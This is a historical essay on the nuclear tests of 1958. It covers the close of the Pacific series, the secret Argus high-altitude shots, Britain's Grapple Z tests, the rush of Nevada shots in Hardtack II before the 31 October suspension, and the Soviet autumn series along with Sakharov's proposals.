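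Reopening the Pacific tests was still physically possible. On 14 August Starbird had proposed announcing only that the test areas were closing, without declaring the series over. But in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) reminded Eisenhower that they had decided to cancel the shot in their discussion on 27 August. No record of that discussion has turned up, so the reason is unknown. A large explosion in the Pacific just after Eisenhower had offered to stop testing would have been awkward, and it would have spread fallout that the small shots proposed for Nevada would not.

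Eisenhower approved the rest of McCone's list on 29 August. The largest shot on it was 20 kilotons, so the missile warhead test could not simply be moved to Nevada. On 8 September the AEC announced that the Pacific tests were complete and that it had lifted the danger areas around the islands.

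## Two smaller series, the American Argus tests and the British Grapple Z tests

The AEC closed its Pacific tests on 8 September without mentioning three shots that a Navy ship had just fired high above the South Atlantic. These shots made up Operation Argus, which the American government kept secret until March 1959. On 8 September Britain was halfway through Grapple Z, a series of four shots at Christmas Island. Both series were under way before Eisenhower spoke on 22 August, although all seven shots came on or after that date.

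### Electrons trapped above the atmosphere

Argus tested an idea from Nicholas Christofilos, a Greek physicist at Livermore. According to *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he had repaired elevators during the Second World War and studied particle physics in his spare time. In late 1957 he suggested that a nuclear explosion several hundred miles up would surround the Earth with a shell of fast electrons.

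*Operation ARGUS 1958* (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), the Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the tests, explains how the Earth's magnetic field can trap electrons from a nuclear explosion. The explosion's radioactive debris emits the electrons. Near the ground, air stops them within a few metres. Above the atmosphere they have almost nothing to hit, and the magnetic field bends their paths into corkscrews that run north and south. The field strengthens towards the magnetic poles, so the corkscrew tightens until the electron turns round and spirals back towards the other pole. An electron that turns 185 miles above New York travels to the southern hemisphere and back about ten times a second. The electrons also drift eastward and encircle the planet within a few hours. Those that turn too low run into air and make it glow, as in a natural aurora.

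The military wanted to know what such a shell could do. A warhead of several megatons, exploded high enough, might disrupt radio and radar, damage the fuzes of missiles that flew through the electrons, or endanger the crews of spacecraft. Goodpaster recorded that Killian told Eisenhower about the predicted effect on 25 February 1958, and that they discussed whether it could blank out radars of certain wavelengths.

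### Less than four months to prepare

About twenty physicists had just spent two weeks at Livermore studying the theory. They concluded that Teak, the large high-altitude shot planned for the Pacific, would show only a limited effect, and they recommended a separate test as soon as possible. Eisenhower approved the idea on 6 March and the operation on 1 May. The first shot followed on 27 August, although a test series normally took a year or more to prepare.

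Rear Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who commanded the ships, wrote in his final report that the political climate had "rendered the future of nuclear testing politically uncertain" and had made the planning urgent. His planners worked to a deadline of 1 September, when Hardtack I was due to end. Other officials that spring were assuming that a suspension might start on the same day. The physicists wanted an early test because they feared that the effect could seriously degrade American defences, but the expected ban better explains why the planners could not postpone the test.

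To meet the deadline, Mustin's force used the X-17a missile, which was readily available but could not climb very high. From the equator it would not have reached the part of the magnetic field that the physicists wanted, so the ships had to go far south. The deadline also led Livermore to advise measuring only what was essential to show that the effect existed.

The missile was not very reliable either. Of four missiles test-launched off California, the second failed after 25 seconds and the third broke up within three. Part of the third, including the container for the warhead, fell within 300 feet of the launching ship, the *Norton Sound*. Engineers changed the design and the fourth launch succeeded on 24 July, but the ship had to sail a week later, so there was no time for another trial. Technicians worked day and night to assemble the three missiles that would carry nuclear warheads.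 The last came aboard on 1 August, two and a half hours before departure. Lockheed assured the captain that the fault could not recur, but he still sealed the ship for each firing as if for an atomic attack, and rigged extra hoses to wash down the deck.

When Eisenhower made his offer on 22 August, the *Norton Sound* was one day from its rendezvous with the rest of the force. Argus was part of the rush because planners had already brought it forward, expecting a halt, but the ten weeks' notice did not prompt it. If anything, the notice relieved the pressure. High winds and a defective relay delayed the third shot until 6 September, five days past the deadline, but the delay no longer mattered because the halt would not begin until 31 October.

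### What the three shots showed

Each warhead had a yield of one to two kilotons and exploded between about 200 and 480 kilometres up. Nobody could measure the yield at that height, so the planners had chosen a proven design whose yield they could predict.

The first missile veered off course and its warhead exploded too low. The second flew straight but also fell short of the intended height, possibly because its third stage failed. Only the third missile reached the intended height. The original plan had provided for two shots. In June, Mustin's staff suggested adding a third to improve the chance of success, and on 3 July the AEC agreed to release another warhead. With more time, the planners could have repeated a failed shot the following year, but they expected a ban and so had to take a spare with them.

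Explorer IV, a satellite that the Army had launched on 26 July, provided the main measurements. After the first shot it detected a band of electrons about 200 miles thick, with two to five times the normal radiation. Rockets fired from Virginia, Florida and Puerto Rico detected nothing after the first shot but a clear increase after the second. Explorer V failed to reach orbit, and all six Navy attempts to launch small satellites from a fighter aircraft failed. A ship near the Azores, at the northern end of the magnetic field lines, was well placed to photograph the glow from the third shot, but its sky camera was not switched on.

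Even so, the satellite confirmed Christofilos's theory, and the electrons stayed in place for weeks. They also interfered with radar signals. In *Preliminary Results of the ARGUS Experiment*, Killian (1958) told Eisenhower on 3 November that the experiment was "probably the most spectacular ever conducted". The shots were much too small to show whether a megaton warhead could disable missiles in this way.

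### Seven months of secrecy

Jones and colleagues call Argus the only clandestine American series in 17 years of atmospheric testing. One reason for the secrecy was that the electrons would spread around the world, and any country with suitable instruments could measure them if it knew when to look. The cover story was that the *Norton Sound* was preparing for missile firings in a remote part of the Pacific and that the Atlantic ships were testing new equipment in different climates. Mustin issued one set of orders that supported this story and a top-secret set with the real story. Most of the roughly 4,500 men did not know the purpose of the voyage. The force declared no danger zone and relied on aircraft to search the sea for 300 nautical miles around before a firing.

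In a letter to Killian of 2 February 1959, The New York Times said it had learned of the plans well before the shots and had held the story at the urgent request of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which promised that the Times would be the first to publish. The Times now doubted that it could wait much longer, because Christofilos had published a paper on the effect, science reporters were asking questions, and the United States had to release Explorer IV's data by September under the rules of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme. All six scientists whom the Times had consulted thought that a limited account would reveal no secrets.

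James Van Allen, the physicist who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, also pressed for release. As Wellerstein shows, he argued that secrecy had little practical use, and that the Soviet Union might perform the same experiment and take the credit. The Times published the story on 19 March 1959, and the government confirmed it the same day. Time called the story the biggest news beat of the year.

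The White House had been preparing its defence since January. In *Release of Information on ARGUS* (1959), a White House memorandum to Killian, an official suggested saying that the shots were one aspect of Hardtack, that the government had never had a policy of announcing every shot, and that Argus was a scientific experiment, not a weapon test in the usual sense. He also suggested saying that there had been no unannounced explosions after 31 October.

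The last point mattered most for the halt because it meant that the United States had kept its word. The claim about Hardtack was weaker. Argus was first code-named Hardtack-Argus, but the Defense Department had ordered it run separately from the Pacific series, and it took place in another ocean. The secrecy was also awkward because Eisenhower had written to Khrushchev in April, a month after approving the idea of Argus, to reproach him for not matching the American and British promise to announce test series in advance. For seven months, public counts of American tests during the notice period omitted the three Argus tests.

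### What Britain still had to prove

By the summer of 1958 British designers knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Their shot of 28 April, Grapple Y, had yielded about three megatons, close to what they had predicted. But they still needed a lighter weapon, and they had found that radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion could make their bombs go off too early and fizzle. Plutonium bombs were especially vulnerable. A defender might therefore disable an incoming British warhead by exploding a nuclear weapon close to it.

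Boosting with fusion fuel could make the first stage of a hydrogen bomb smaller and less vulnerable. Designers at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, used Grapple Z to test two kinds of boosting and two large bombs.

| Date (1958) | Shot | Yield | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Pennant | 24 kilotons | A fission bomb boosted with solid fusion fuel |
| 2 September | Flagpole | 1.2 megatons | A smaller version of the Grapple Y bomb |
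| 11 September | Halliard | 800 kilotons | A three-stage bomb meant to resist radiation without boosting |
| 23 September | Burgee | 25 kilotons | A fission bomb boosted with tritium gas |

Bombers dropped the two large weapons, and the two small ones hung from balloons. For Burgee, a generator on the bomb began making tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, 28 minutes before the explosion. About 500 people watched in ordinary clothes, according to *The Medieval Dragon has Breathed across the Surface of the Earth*, a history from the British test veterans' association. By the end of the series, Aldermaston had demonstrated everything it needed for a megaton bomb that weighed no more than a ton and would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

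Eisenhower's announcement did not prompt the Grapple Z tests. *GRAPPLE 'Z'*, an Imperial War Museums catalogue entry, describes a film that shows balloon crews starting their training in January and extra servicemen and equipment reaching the island in July. Planners had tentatively scheduled the first shot for 15 August, but it went off a week late, on the day of the announcement, and Khrushchev used the coincidence against the West. In May Macmillan had still approved only two of the four shots. He may have added the others because he expected a ban, but the planners had assumed four all along, so he may have been approving the series in stages.

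The Americans had very probably postponed the halt for the sake of the British Grapple Z series, but the British finished about three weeks before Macmillan's earliest estimate.

### The exchange of weapons information

Britain also had less to lose from a halt than a year earlier. A 1946 American law had ended the wartime sharing of nuclear secrets. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Macmillan urged Eisenhower to pool the two countries' resources. Congress changed the law, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that allowed them to exchange weapon designs.

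Macmillan wanted to be sure of this before he gave up testing. On 19 August Eisenhower promised him to be as generous with information "as the law will permit". Macmillan gladly accepted, but pointed out that Britain had spent twelve years building its nuclear capacity. Two days later, in the letter Dulles forwarded to Washington, he gave thanks for the clear assurances and insisted that his objections to the American plan had not been simply about protecting the British weapons programme. That may be so, but American designs would make up for at least some of the tests Britain would give up.

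The first meeting under the agreement took place in Washington from 25 to 27 August, a few days after Pennant. The British described two small fission devices, one tested and one not yet tested. The Atomic Energy Commission reported to Congress that Britain had clearly reached an advanced stage and that some of its work would benefit the United States. It judged that British two-stage hydrogen bombs were at about the level of American knowledge in 1954 and 1955. It did not expect to adopt any British weapon whole, but it was interested in several developments, including British work on high explosives.

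At the second meeting, in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, the Americans gave the British blueprints for the Polaris missile warhead, the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and several other warheads. Britain later built its own version of the Mark 28 because that was cheaper than developing a new bomb. Much of what Aldermaston proved in Grapple Z therefore mattered less for British weapons than its designers had expected.

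The tests still had some value in the exchange, because the British knew that the Americans would share more if they got something in return. But the Americans had already formed their good opinion by the end of August, when Britain had fired only one of the four shots. They were interested in Halliard, though, and Macmillan noted in his diary that they were keen for Britain to complete the series. They planned about ten more small tests of their own before the end of October and, he wrote, "would not wish us to stop before them". He was pleased, because he could now defend the British tests in Parliament as complementing the American ones.

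Two scientists from Los Alamos watched one of the large shots at Christmas Island in September. In return, the AEC invited British observers to Nevada for the week of 5 October, when the American autumn series would be under way.

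## Hardtack II, the American Nevada tests of September and October 1958

The Nevada series that the AEC invited British observers to watch was small at first: in June 1958 Eisenhower approved five weapon shots and about eight safety tests, all underground. Between 12 September and 30 October crews fired 37 shots, 24 of them above ground. That was two more shots than in the Pacific that spring and summer. The expected ban had enlarged the Pacific series mainly because officials stopped objecting to more shots. Its connection to the growth of the Nevada series is much clearer, because the AEC issued the order to enlarge that series on 22 August, the day of Eisenhower's announcement.

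### The small series approved in June

Planners first called the series Millrace. Eisenhower had withheld his approval in January, when he agreed to the Pacific tests, so Strauss asked again on 12 June, pointing out that crews were already digging tunnels in Nevada and that the preparations were growing every week. One of the five weapon shots was for a medium artillery warhead. Eisenhower signed the next day, and ICAAD holds the letter with his endorsement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* dates his approval to late August and attributes the delay to his concern for the disarmament talks. That concern may explain why he held back in January, but in late August he was enlarging a series he had already approved.

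Fallout from an earlier safety test, fired in the open, reached Los Angeles in December 1957 and caused a furore, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). Ogle was a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on American tests since 1945. *LASL Monthly Program Reports* records that Hollywood complained about spoiled film. Los Alamos therefore agreed to fire its next safety tests at the bottom of 500-foot drilled holes.

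Officials tried to speed up the series well before the announcement. On 13 June Starbird asked the laboratories whether they could finish by November if they took every necessary short cut and had no limit on spending, and they said they could. Los Alamos also decided to dig two 3,000-foot tunnels so that it could add full-scale weapon shots, but it stopped work on them in July because the devices would not be ready before December. At the beginning of August the planners were still planning much the same small series. They expected to start by mid-September and finish around mid-November, so a stop on 31 October would shorten their schedule by about two weeks.

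### How the list grew after 22 August

On the day of the announcement, Starbird telephoned the laboratories and the AEC's Albuquerque office to ask which tests they could fire in Nevada by 31 October. They answered the same day. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, offered to begin safety tests within three weeks and sent a list of small devices that interested the armed forces. He proposed to fire most of them in the atmosphere, by any means his staff could arrange. Edward Teller, the director of Livermore, replied that his laboratory could finish its work underground.

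Starbird sent his instructions the same day. He wanted up to nine small weapon shots and up to seven safety tests in Nevada, as well as the missile-warhead test in the Pacific that Eisenhower soon rejected. Ogle writes that Starbird told the laboratories to fire as many relevant shots as possible by 31 October, and to postpone research, development and production where necessary. Starbird also renamed the series Hardtack Phase II for political reasons, presumably because a second phase of a known operation would attract less criticism than a new one.

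The letter that Eisenhower approved on 29 August contained the same numbers. McCone told him that six of the nine weapon shots were already in the autumn plan, one more than Eisenhower had approved in June. He called the tests "essential to the advancement of our weapons technology". All were small, with five below a kiloton and the largest at 20 kilotons. McCone also said that the AEC would review the list again the following week and might add to it. That day he and the Secretary of Defense announced about ten small explosions.

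| Stage | Weapon shots | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's approval of 13 June | 5 | about 8 |
| Eisenhower's approval of 29 August | 9 | up to 7 |
| Nevada planning board, 9 September | up to 11 | several |
| Later approval | 15, plus 1 contingent | 10 to 12 |
| Fired by 30 October | 19 | 18 |

The Atomic Energy Commission reported the later approval in its quarterly report to Congress of 6 November but did not say when the approval was given. It probably came after 9 September, because on that day the planning board was still working with no more than eleven weapon shots.

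*Operation Hardtack II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), the Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the series, lists 14 shots in the plan before the announcement and 32 in the accelerated plan that replaced it. Officials added six more during the series, and crews fired all but one of the 38.

Five of the late additions can be identified because the AEC's report, which names the weapon shots of the series, leaves them out: Socorro, Sanford, De Baca, Humboldt and Santa Fe, all fired in the second half of October. The table in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) shows that Humboldt repeated an earlier fizzle, and that Socorro, De Baca and Santa Fe used devices similar to ones that had already fizzled. Many of the added safety tests were repeats too. In June, Los Alamos had planned three safety tests, but it fired nine, several of them because a design had proved unsafe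 a few days before.

The series grew because officials asked the laboratories in late August what else they could get ready, and because designers asked in October to retest weapons that had failed. In an ordinary year, many of those repeats could have waited for Trumpet, the next Nevada series, for which Starbird had been planning about 15 shots in the spring of 1959. The suspension ruled out Trumpet unless testing resumed early. Without Trumpet, any design that failed in October would stay unfinished for at least a year.

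McCone's August letter came with a list of what the AEC expected each of the nine weapon shots to contribute to the weapons programme. Ogle remembers the series as "a wild operation" in which plans changed continually and new requests kept going to the President and coming from the Defense Department. Eisenhower had pressed the AEC for months to keep the Pacific series small, but there is no sign that he refused any of the Nevada shots. They were far smaller than the Pacific shots and would spread far less fallout, and he had already set the date they would end.

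### Eight shots in September and 29 in October

The series began three days ahead of schedule, on 12 September, with a Los Alamos safety test. Crews fired eight shots that month, six of them safety tests. They fired 29 in October, including 13 from the 24th to the 30th, and the Soviet Union complained about that pace. The busiest day was 22 October, when they fired four shots between 5.30 a.m. and 3.40 p.m.

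Delays caused some of the crowding at the end. The AEC's report lists Wrangell, a test of part of the Polaris warhead, for 10 October. The later schedule that Ponton and colleagues reproduce has it on 20 October, and it went off on the 22nd. Blanca, the largest shot, slipped from 25 October to the 29th and then to the 30th. In other series a late shot made the operation longer, as Teak and Orange had done in the Pacific, but the end date in Nevada was fixed, so every delay left more shots for the last few days.

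To save time, the laboratories mainly moved tests above ground, but they also sometimes traded firing sites so that whichever was ready could go ahead. On 25 August Starbird told Livermore that it did not yet have to limit itself to underground tests, and he put three of its seven shots on balloons. On 9 September the planning board still expected six weapon shots in tunnels, but only four took place there. Another ten were fired from balloons and five on towers. Half of the 18 safety tests were underground.

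In June, AEC officials had drafted a public announcement saying that the autumn series would be entirely underground and would release no radiation into the atmosphere. But the deadline meant that all the tests had to be finished in ten weeks, and a balloon shot was the quickest kind to add because it needed no tunnel.

### Small warheads and safe ones

Nuclear Weapon Archive puts Hardtack II's total yield at 45.8 kilotons, compared with 35.6 megatons for the Pacific series. Blanca released 22 kilotons. Seven other shots released between one and six kilotons each, and the remaining 29 released about one kiloton in total.

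The laboratories were working on only a few weapons. At least 29 of the 37 shots between them tested no more than seven designs. At least ten were for one small warhead, and many others were for the Polaris submarine missile. Others tested an artillery shell, a warhead for shooting down missiles, and the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire.

Two of the weapon shots, Hamilton and Humboldt, were also effects tests for the Defense Department. Before the Hamilton shot on 15 October, soldiers and scientists put instruments, pigs and mice in foxholes and armoured personnel carriers near the tower, with some of the equipment only 4.5 metres from it. They wanted to know what heat, blast and radiation a very small weapon would produce on a battlefield. The designers expected a yield of 20 to 50 tons, but Hamilton yielded 1.2 tons. Humboldt repeated the test on 29 October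 with fewer experiments and yielded 7.8 tons.

The halt would also make it hard to prove later that a weapon was safe in an accident. According to Ponton and colleagues, the designers aimed for a nuclear yield below that of four pounds of high explosive in the safety tests. If a new weapon had not passed before 31 October, the armed forces would have to do without it, accept the risk or wait until testing resumed.

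This proved hard. The opening shot, Otero, was supposed to yield between zero and 40 tons and yielded 38. Los Alamos tried again five days later and got 15 tons, then got 1.5 tons four days after that. A fourth attempt on 5 October yielded 5.5 tons. Neptune, a Livermore test of the Polaris design, was supposed to yield no more than 10 tons but yielded 115. Only three of the 18 safety tests had no measurable yield, although the laboratories accepted some of the others as successes.

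### Why so many shots fizzled

Many of the weapon shots had the opposite problem and yielded far too little.

| Shot | Date (October unless stated) | Predicted yield (kilotons) | Actual yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mora | 29 September | 9 to 15 | 2 |
| Lea | 13 | 9 to 15 | 1.4 |
| Wrangell | 22 | 5 to 10 | 0.115 |
| Socorro | 22 | 5 to 9 | 6 |
| Evans | 28 | 2 to 8 | 0.055 |

Mora and Lea were full-yield tests of the small Los Alamos warhead whose safety tests kept failing. Socorro, another full-yield test of the same weapon, worked. Wrangell and Evans both tested parts of the Polaris warhead. Wrangell, which was meant to explode, yielded 115 tons, exactly as much as Neptune, the failed safety test of a Polaris device.

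Haste may have caused the fizzles. The designers had days rather than months between shots, and Bradbury had worried as early as January about "our frenzied design and test programs". Libby had suspected that the Pacific shots were disappointing because the laboratories had not finished analyzing older data, and they had even less time for analysis in Nevada.

Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a different explanation: designs that exploded properly often proved unsafe, and the changes that made them safe often led to a fizzle. The order of the tests fits this well. The Los Alamos warhead first released too much energy in its safety tests, then too little when the laboratory tried it at full yield.

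The timing of the fizzles also counts against haste as the main cause. If haste were the main cause, the failures should be concentrated among the late additions and in the frantic last week. But Mora fizzled in September, before the pace picked up. Evans, which also fizzled, had been planned since at least early April, when scientists meeting at Livermore arranged to take measurements at it, though the device may have changed in the meantime. Socorro and Sanford were apparently late additions, and both worked. Blanca went off on the last day and slightly exceeded its predicted 20 kilotons. The Pacific shots had also disappointed, after much longer preparation.

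The designers would probably have had most of these failures in any year, but the deadline affected how they responded. After Mora fizzled, Los Alamos fired a similar device two weeks later, and when that fizzled too, it fired a third, Socorro, nine days after that. Socorro gave the yield they wanted, so repeated firing worked in this case, but it used many shots. Similar devices fired in the last week, De Baca and Santa Fe, again fell below expectations. With six months to study the results of Mora, instead of the 32 days it had, the laboratory might have needed fewer attempts.

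### Leaks from the underground shots

Some radioactive material escaped from the underground shots. Crews left six of the Los Alamos safety shafts unfilled, and people called these shots "roman candles", after the firework, because hot gas shot out of the top. Most of the debris stayed in the shafts, and what escaped did not rise high enough to travel far. Two of the three safety tests in tunnels vented, meaning that radioactive gas broke through to the surface. Blanca vented too, although it was 987 feet down. Its cloud rose to 7,700 feet above the ground and drifted southwest.

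Despite these leaks and the open-air shots, the series released only about 5 percent as much radioactive iodine as the Nevada tests of 1957, mainly because its yields were low. A single open-air shot in 1957 yielded 74 kilotons, more than all 37 Hardtack II shots combined.

### Plans for testing after 31 October

While the crews prepared, the laboratory directors argued about what they might still do once the suspension began. On 29 August, in *TWX to General Starbird*, Teller (1958) proposed that explosions below a certain yield stay legal, with the limit set at 100 tons or higher. He argued that a ban on such small shots would be unenforceable because the Geneva experts' system could not detect and identify anything below a kiloton. He also wanted to allow any experiment whose nuclear yield did not exceed the energy of the high explosive, since he did not regard that as a weapon test.

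Of the 37 shots in Hardtack II, 26 yielded less than 100 tons, though several of those were fizzles meant to yield more.

Teller also doubted that the autumn shots would settle how well instruments could detect underground explosions, though he promised to collect as much information as possible before 31 October. Logan and Blanca did give seismologists two explosions larger than Rainier, the single shot on which the Geneva experts had based their underground figures. Teller thought that engineers could learn to muffle underground explosions, and he wanted further shots to find out how. Muffling would have made a ban harder to police, so in arguing for more tests he was partly arguing against the agreement that the tests were supposed to inform.

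Starbird replied on 4 September that a 100-ton limit was politically unacceptable. He agreed that safety tests were not weapon tests and thought planning for them should continue, with yields of a few pounds or less and the President's approval for firing them. He later told the directors that the American negotiators would seek permission for safety tests of up to ten tons. Bradbury objected in October that any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of Eisenhower's offer, and that inspectors could not tell a safety test from any other explosion. He argued that if the halt was worth having, a few safety tests would not change the balance. He still intended to continue developing weapons by every means that did not involve a nuclear explosion.

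The two men disagreed about the halt as much as about safety tests. Bradbury had hoped since January that a pause would give his staff time to think, while Teller wanted to keep as much testing as he could. When the Soviet government indicated that it might continue testing after 30 October, Starbird asked both laboratories on 28 October what they could fire in the next three or six months. According to Ogle, Bradbury "came close to rebellion". He answered that it was time to stop for a while and take stock, whatever the politics, and only weakly mentioned a few tests his laboratory could carry out if it had to.

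### The last night

On the morning of 30 October, three tests of the Polaris warhead remained. The best account of how the series ended is the minutes of a meeting the next day, when Starbird described the tests to the commissioners. The first, evidently Blanca, exploded in its tunnel and gave the yield the designers wanted, but they had not yet shown that this version of the warhead was safe. The second, evidently Titania, tested the safety of a modified version early that afternoon. It released the equivalent of about 400 pounds of high explosive, a hundred times the four-pound goal, but the AEC accepted it as proof that the design was safe.

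The third device, which other accounts call Adams, hung from a balloon 1,500 feet up. It was very probably meant to show that the version just judged safe would also explode properly. The crew planned to fire it that afternoon, but atmospheric conditions would have carried the blast towards the Las Vegas area and damaged buildings there, so they waited. At 11 p.m. the weather seemed clear. They set off a charge of ordinary explosive to see how the blast would travel, found the shot would be safe, and scheduled it for 11.30. Starbird approved. Then the weather changed again, and the earliest new time was 2 a.m.

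Starbird asked the State Department, which told him that the Geneva talks would open at 9 a.m. Washington time. It was 2 a.m. in Nevada and 5 a.m. in Washington, so he had four hours left. Eisenhower had promised to stop testing when the negotiations began, so the shot would still have been allowed. Starbird cancelled it anyway because of the likely "political and psychological repercussions" of firing so late. He told the commissioners that there would always be a question whether he should have gone ahead, given how much the test mattered to Polaris. They agreed unanimously that he had been right to cancel.

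Later accounts differ from the minutes. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the balloon hung over the test site all day and night on 31 October. Ponton and colleagues also place the planned shot on the 31st, and they say that the blast would have damaged Indian Springs, a small town near the test site, rather than Las Vegas. The later accounts may have taken their date from the last proposed time, which did fall on 31 October, and the "Las Vegas area" in the minutes could include Indian Springs. The minutes are the better evidence because they record what the man who made the decision said within hours of making it. The crew lowered Adams to the ground and disarmed it some time after midnight.

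## The Soviet tests of autumn 1958

Soviet crews fired the last of their autumn shots at Novaya Zemlya on 25 October, five days before the Nevada series ended. In 26 days they had set off 19 devices with a combined yield of about 12.8 megatons, about 280 times that of all 37 Nevada shots. American letters, minutes and telephone calls show who added shots to the Nevada list, and when. Few comparable Soviet papers are public, so the main evidence for Moscow's reasons is a conversation Khrushchev had in September, a page of memoirs by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and the list of shots itself.

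### What Khrushchev told Kaoru Yasui

On 13 September Khrushchev received Kaoru Yasui, a Japanese professor who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Yasui recalled the Soviet halt of 31 March, regretted that the Americans and British had not followed it, and asked about the prospects for a general ban. According to the Wilson Center's *A Brief Record of Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Prof. K. Yasui* (1958), Khrushchev replied that the Soviet press would announce new tests within two days. When Yasui asked whether the tests would start in the next few days, Khrushchev said they would start at the beginning of October. He explained that his government was giving notice early because the tests would take place in the northern seas and ships had to leave the area.

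He gave Yasui two reasons for testing again. He said that the Soviet Union could not let the United States and Britain keep testing and so change the "correlation of forces which has developed in our favor". He also thought that the Soviet tests would give people everywhere, above all in the United States, West Germany and Japan, a new chance to force Washington and London into an immediate agreement.

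Two weeks earlier, in the published replies that Arkadev circulated at the United Nations, Khrushchev had sounded less confident. He said his government had known that stopping alone might put it at a disadvantage to the NATO countries, and he accused the West of using the Soviet halt to gain a military lead. He later told Yasui that he had to protect a Soviet lead. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Soviet officials used "correlation of forces" to cover political and economic strength as well as weapons. Khrushchev need not have meant that Soviet bombs were better than American ones, and Bethe's panel in Washington was sure that they were not.

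Khrushchev's second reason fits what Soviet diplomats did next. In August he had urged the UN General Assembly to speak out on testing, and he told Yasui that the question should go to the United Nations. On 4 October, four days after the first shots, the Soviet delegation proposed a resolution to end all tests immediately. India made a similar proposal the next day, and another with eleven African and Asian countries on 14 October. But the British minister Allan Noble called the Soviet proposal an ultimatum, and the United States inspired a rival resolution from 17 countries to suspend tests only while the Geneva talks lasted. Khrushchev got some of the pressure he wanted, but neither Western government gave up its autumn tests.

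These reactions come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958), a newsletter written in mid-October. The newsletter dates the end of the Soviet halt to the first explosions on 30 September and does not mention a warning two weeks earlier. If the notice that Khrushchev described appeared in the Soviet press, it evidently attracted little attention in Washington. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly justified the new series as necessary to match the number of Western tests. Two days after the series began, Moscow confirmed that it would come to Geneva on 31 October, though it now wanted foreign ministers to lead the delegations.

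The conversation with Yasui is better evidence of timing than of motive. Khrushchev was talking to a sympathetic visitor who would soon go home to a large peace movement, and he said he wanted everyone to understand the Soviet steps correctly, so he had reason to describe the tests as forced on him and good for the cause. But he had no obvious reason to mislead Yasui about the date, and the first shots came only a day earlier than he said.

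### Sakharov's proposals and Kurchatov's journey

Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, came to doubt testing through a propaganda assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, asked him to write an article against the American "clean" bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov calculated that the radioactive carbon from a one-megaton clean bomb would kill 6,600 people worldwide over the next 8,000 years. He published the work in 1958, shortly after the Soviet halt began.

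If every megaton of the autumn series produced as much carbon as Sakharov's clean bomb, the series would eventually kill about 85,000 people by his method, not counting deaths from other kinds of fallout. The method assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm, which not everyone accepted in 1958. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported experiments on mice at an American laboratory in which strontium-90 seemed to cause cancer only above a certain dose. But Sakharov believed his numbers, and he thought a test-ban agreement might be delayed by several years, allowing tens or even hundreds of megatons of further explosions.

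In September 1958 he took five proposals to Kurchatov. They appear on a page of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies:

1. Do not test within a year of Khrushchev's announcement of the halt.
2. Redesign the devices waiting for a test so that the armed forces could, in principle, deploy them without one.
3. Drop the rule that no weapon could enter service until it had gone through a test.
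4. Invest heavily in computers and new methods of calculation, to replace some tests.
5. Develop experiments that imitate parts of an explosion without a full-scale shot.

The first proposal would have kept the Soviet Union from testing until at least 31 March 1959. By then the United States and Britain would have suspended testing for five months, and Khrushchev would have lost his main complaint. The other four proposals were meant to limit the harm that the delay would do to the weapons programme. Under the existing rule every new warhead needed its own test, so a ban would have left the unfinished designs useless. Sakharov wanted to change both the rule and the designs, presumably by keeping new devices close to ones that had already worked.

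Much of what Sakharov proposed was ahead of its time. The slide that shows the memoir page sets his proposals beside parts of the much later American programme for maintaining weapons without nuclear tests, which relies on simulation and laboratory experiments. Designers could not have replaced many tests with calculations on the computers of 1958, and Sakharov proposed investing in such methods because they did not yet exist.

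Sakharov went to Kurchatov because he thought nobody else had any chance of influencing Khrushchev. They talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage, in the grounds of his institute. Kurchatov broadly agreed and said he would fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, if his doctors let him. They had cut his working hours after an illness two years before.

Kurchatov went to Yalta but failed to persuade Khrushchev. Sakharov did not know the details of their conversation, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and never again trusted Kurchatov, who died a year and a half later.

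Sakharov gives no day for the talk on the bench or the flight. Khrushchev told Yasui on 13 September that he was resting, which fits the holiday Kurchatov mentioned, so Kurchatov could have visited Yalta shortly before or after that date. If he went before, Khrushchev had already heard the case for waiting when he told Yasui that the tests would go ahead. A later visit would have meant asking Khrushchev to reverse a decision that a foreign visitor already knew and the newspapers were about to print. That would help explain Khrushchev's anger, but he might have resented the advice at any time.

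Sakharov's own chronology contains a mistake. He writes that the new tests took place "a couple of months later", but the first shots came on 30 September, less than a month after any September conversation with Kurchatov. The interval is probably wrong, and the two men probably did meet in September rather than in late July or early August. Sakharov supported his first proposal by remarking that the Americans and British had said a year was all they needed, which sounds like a memory of the one-year suspension that Eisenhower offered on 22 August. He may have been thinking of the largest shots, which came in the second half of October, when he gave the interval.

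### Nineteen shots in 26 days

Khalturin and colleagues list the yield of every shot. Later lists also match seven of them to warheads for particular missiles.

| Date (1958) | Yield (kilotons) | Missile warhead, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 1,200 and 900 | R-12 (both) |
| 2 October | 290 and 40 | |
| 4 October | 9 | |
| 5 October | 15 | |
| 6 October | 5.5 | |
| 10 October | 68 | |
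| 12 October | 1,450 | R-13 |
| 15 October | 1,500 | R-13 |
| 18 October | 2,900 | R-7 |
| 19 October | 40 and a failure | |
| 20 October | 440 | |
| 21 October | 2 | |
| 22 October | 2,800 | R-7 |
| 24 October | 1,000 | R-12 |
| 25 October | 190 and a failure | |

The table lists warheads for three missiles: the medium-range R-12, the submarine-launched R-13, and the R-7, the intercontinental rocket that had also launched Sputnik. Seven shots of these warheads produced more than nine-tenths of the total yield. Bombers dropped the warheads, so the shots tested the explosives and not the missiles.

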